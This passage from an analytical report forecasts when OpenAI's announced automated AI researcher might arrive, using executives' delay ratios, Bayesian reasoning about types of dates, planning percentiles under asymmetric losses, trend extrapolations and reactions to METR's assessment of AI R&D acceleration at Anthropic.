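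Ratios multiply, so the average of the group's ratio and the speaker's own should be geometric. If the group typically takes 1.7 times as long as announced and the speaker has delivered once, exactly on time, her own ratio is 1 and the combined ratio is the square root of 1.7 × 1, or about 1.3.

Past dates also have to be independent to count as separate evidence. Musk's twenty or so self-driving dates mostly share one mistake, so they should count as perhaps two or three in a forecast about rockets, though they count for more in a forecast about the next self-driving date.

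### OpenAI's date for an automated researcher

Sam Altman announced the March 2028 goal at the end of October 2025, 29 months ahead. The best available estimate of the ratio for the group is the range of 1 to 3 that Todd found for AI company leaders. If this range covers 80% of cases, with 10% on each side, and the ratios follow a lognormal distribution, the median ratio is the square root of 1 × 3, or about 1.7. Multiplying by 29 months gives a median of about 50 months, around the end of 2029, and an 80% range of about 29 to 87 months, from March 2028 to January 2033.

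Two of these steps are assumptions. The first is that Todd's rule of thumb can be treated as an 80% range. The second is that delays grow in proportion to the time announced, since his ratio came from six-month claims and is applied here to a 29-month goal. If leaders instead run up to a year late however far away the date is, the range narrows to March 2028 through March 2029. Sergey Brin's five-year date for self-driving cars came true about three years late, which fits proportional delay better, but it is only one case.

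OpenAI also has its own record, since it announced its "research intern" on time in September 2026. Whether that counts depends on the definition, because the September definition no longer mentioned follow-up experiments. An outsider who holds OpenAI to its original words, and doubts that the intern meets them, should treat the goal as unmet. The ratio would then be at least 1.2, because OpenAI had announced 11 months and 13 had passed by early December 2026. The table uses k = 1, which is a guess.

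| How the outsider grades the intern | Median for the automated researcher | 80% range | Chance by March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 50 months (end of 2029) | 29–87 months | 10% |
| Met on time | 38 months (end of 2028) | 24–61 months | 23% |
| Not yet met | 54 months (spring 2030) | 32–91 months | 6% |

Grading one milestone differently moves the median by 16 months. An on-time result moves the forecast more than a recent miss does. Most dates in this group run more than 20% late, so a miss recorded as a ratio of "at least 1.2" adds little information.

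The definition of the researcher has also changed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was aiming in October 2025 for a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects, and in March 2026 for a system of several agents that could independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. By September, OpenAI described a researcher "that can work under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment, though Fortune (2026) still described it that month as a system that could set its own research questions.

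A supervised researcher could arrive well before an autonomous one. If OpenAI announces a supervised researcher in March 2028, it will have met the goal as described in September 2026, but perhaps not as first described. The university should decide now which of the two would change its hiring, and forecast that one. Current results don't establish how far apart the two are. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents did much better at checking on training runs, but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

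### When the type of date is uncertain

Different types of date fail at different rates, but delay ratios from a mixed group don't show this. An outsider who can't tell which type she has been given can average over them. The inputs in this table are illustrative and describe an executive whose sincere forecasts come true slightly less than half the time and whose other dates are much too early.

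| Type of date | Probability at the start | Chance of being on time | Probability after one on-time result | Probability after one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere forecast | 40% | 45% | 71% | 30% |
| Motivational deadline | 30% | 15% | 18% | 34% |
| Strategic date | 30% | 10% | 12% | 36% |

The overall chance of being on time is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 25.5%. Sincere forecasts contribute 18 of those 25.5 percentage points, so if the executive delivers on time, the probability that the date was sincere is about 71%. If she then gives another date of the same type, its chance of being on time rises to about 36%. A miss would lower that chance only to about 22%, because misses are common for all three types.

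This works only if the speaker can't influence the grade. Suppose she can define success afterwards, so that her sincere dates have a 60% chance of being judged met and her strategic and motivational ones have a 50% chance. An on-time result then raises the probability that she was sincere from 40% to just 44%. OpenAI's date for its intern, which the company grades itself, falls somewhere between these cases.

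The 36% here and the 23% in the previous table estimate the same kind of quantity, and neither set of inputs is good enough to justify preferring one estimate. The outsider should not run one calculation after the other, because she would count the same on-time intern twice.

### The date to plan for

Even a perfect median forecast may be the wrong date to put in a plan. An agency that has to write safety rules for automated research would lose a little by finishing too early, since its staff could have spent the time on other work, but it could lose much more by finishing too late. Suppose each month of being unprepared does four times as much harm as each month of being ready too soon.

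The agency can find its date by asking whether to wait another month to get ready. Waiting avoids one unit of loss if the system has not arrived by then and adds four if it has. These balance when the probability of arrival, p, satisfies 4p = 1 − p, so p is 20%. The agency should therefore plan for the 20th percentile of its forecast. Without the intern, that is about 35 months after the announcement, in September 2028, even though the agency expects the researcher at the end of 2029.

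Counting the intern as on time moves the planning date to February 2028, a month before OpenAI's own date. Without counting the intern, the planning date is March 2028, the 10th percentile, if being unprepared is nine times as bad as preparing too early. An agency can therefore be right to prepare for a company's date even when it is 90% sure the company will miss it.

A start-up whose only product needs an automated researcher has the opposite problem. If running out of money too soon costs it four times as much as raising more than it needed, it should plan for the 80th percentile, which is October 2031, 72 months after the announcement. The agency and the start-up would then choose dates three years apart, even if they agreed about every probability.

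Some parts of most preparation also cost much less than others. This year the agency can draft rules and find out whom to call at OpenAI for almost nothing, and it can put off hiring fifty inspectors until the signs are stronger.

### Would it have been better to ignore the executives?

A person who has to plan needs some forecast, and in 2025 and 2026 nearly all the alternatives to executives' forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. That is a reason not to ignore executives altogether, even though ignoring them would be simpler and they gain from early dates while independent forecasters mostly don't.

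Todd joined a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025. One of its questions concerned METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI completes four times out of five. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April 2026. If they made their forecasts when Todd joined, the delay ratio is about 0.5. Todd expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

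One group's predictions took 1.7 times as long as announced to come true, and another's took half as long, so their errors were similar in size but opposite in direction. The geometric average of the two ratios is about 0.9, so someone who had combined the groups' dates would have been close. That was partly luck, because progress was unusually fast. On self-driving cars, someone who ignored Musk completely would have been right for most of a decade.

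The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, noted in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that some company researchers it respects kept predicting automated AI research sooner than it did. The group gave these claims some weight, though not much. It reasoned that if nobody inside the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some insiders' belief that they can must count as evidence for it. This is sound, but it means that the group's forecasts already include a little of the executives' optimism, which an outsider would count twice by averaging those forecasts with an executive's date.

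The group has a decent record by the standard this report applies to executives, although it graded itself. Its August 2026 review found that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a delay ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. Some delay was to be expected because the scenario's dates were modes, not medians.

### Extrapolating trends

An outsider can extrapolate a trend without judging anyone's honesty, but needs a starting point, a growth rate and a finish line. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolated coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, by assuming that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. The finish line was an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

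Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a finish line of 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date is May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested, the date would be November 2027. If the present uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, it would be May 2029. METR thought that study's figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

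These dates are a year and a half apart, and every input is defensible. The model also assumes that the growth rate will hold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A forecast that extended the older, slower trend in 2025 would therefore have given dates that were too late, but the faster trend may be temporary, in which case extending it now will give dates that are too early.

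### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led many independent forecasters to move their dates ahead of OpenAI's in November 2026. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

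Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, which is a higher standard than OpenAI's supervised researcher. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
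|---|---|
| Their full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of employees' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Every author concluded that it would probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That is more than two years before the median date from the delay ratios.

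The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because an outsider who finds three forecasters citing the same report has only one new piece of evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their forecasts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), also starts from it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the report had moved many people toward earlier dates.

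Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the report's estimated speed-up ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outside forecasters can't check the reasoning behind its conclusions.

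Converting a speed-up into a date takes further assumptions. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires software methods to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power contributes the rest. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, the square of that rate. She raises this to about ten because the easy ideas are found first. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally reported. But if labor counted for only a third, researchers would have to work eight to 27 times as fast, the cube of the rate, and further progress would depend more on chips than on clever AI.

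The forecasters' record is another reason for caution. Less than three months before the November update, a speed-up as large as the one they now infer had under a 4% chance in even their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI more than two years later by January 2026, then moved it about a year and a half earlier in April. A planner who copied each revision would have changed plans twice in a year. She should instead accept the direction of the November forecasts and widen their range.

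### Panels, ledgers and markets

The forecasters with the longest public record tend to predict events correctly but get the timing wrong. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. One of the misses was a 2018 prediction that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It had come true by 2022. The report's predictions about products and companies did about twice as well as those about investment and geopolitics.

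Public collections of dated claims can supply the data for delay ratios. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), for instance, links news stories to numbered claims by executives and forecasters, and includes an archived copy of each story. Such an archive protects against the most common problem in step 1, a definition that has changed since the announcement.

Forecasters in a prediction market lose money when they are wrong, but the market's price still needs interpretation. If a contract pays $1 when OpenAI announces an automated researcher by March 2028, its price reflects the chance of an announcement, which OpenAI controls, and not the chance that the system could run a project alone. The price is also lower because traders have to leave their money in the contract until it pays, though this effect is small compared with that of a loosely worded question. If traders could earn 5% a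 year elsewhere, a contract they thought had a 30% chance of paying would sell for about 28 cents with 16 months to go.

The delay ratios give the outsider in step 5 a median of late 2028 to early 2030, while the independent forecasters give a median of 2027. They differ because the ratios measure how leaders' dates turned out before AI sped up research much, while the forecasters assume that the speed-up will continue and that nobody will slow it. But OpenAI did slow down in 2026 and may do so again.

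Suppose she reads the forecasters as giving a 60% chance by March 2028 at full speed, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to miss the date. The risk of a slowdown lowers their figure to 48%. Averaging that with the 23% from the ratios gives about 36%. Trusting the forecasters three times as much as the ratios gives 42%, and trusting them a third as much gives 29%. Her weights are guesses, but none of these results would justify treating March 2028 as either a safe bet or hype.
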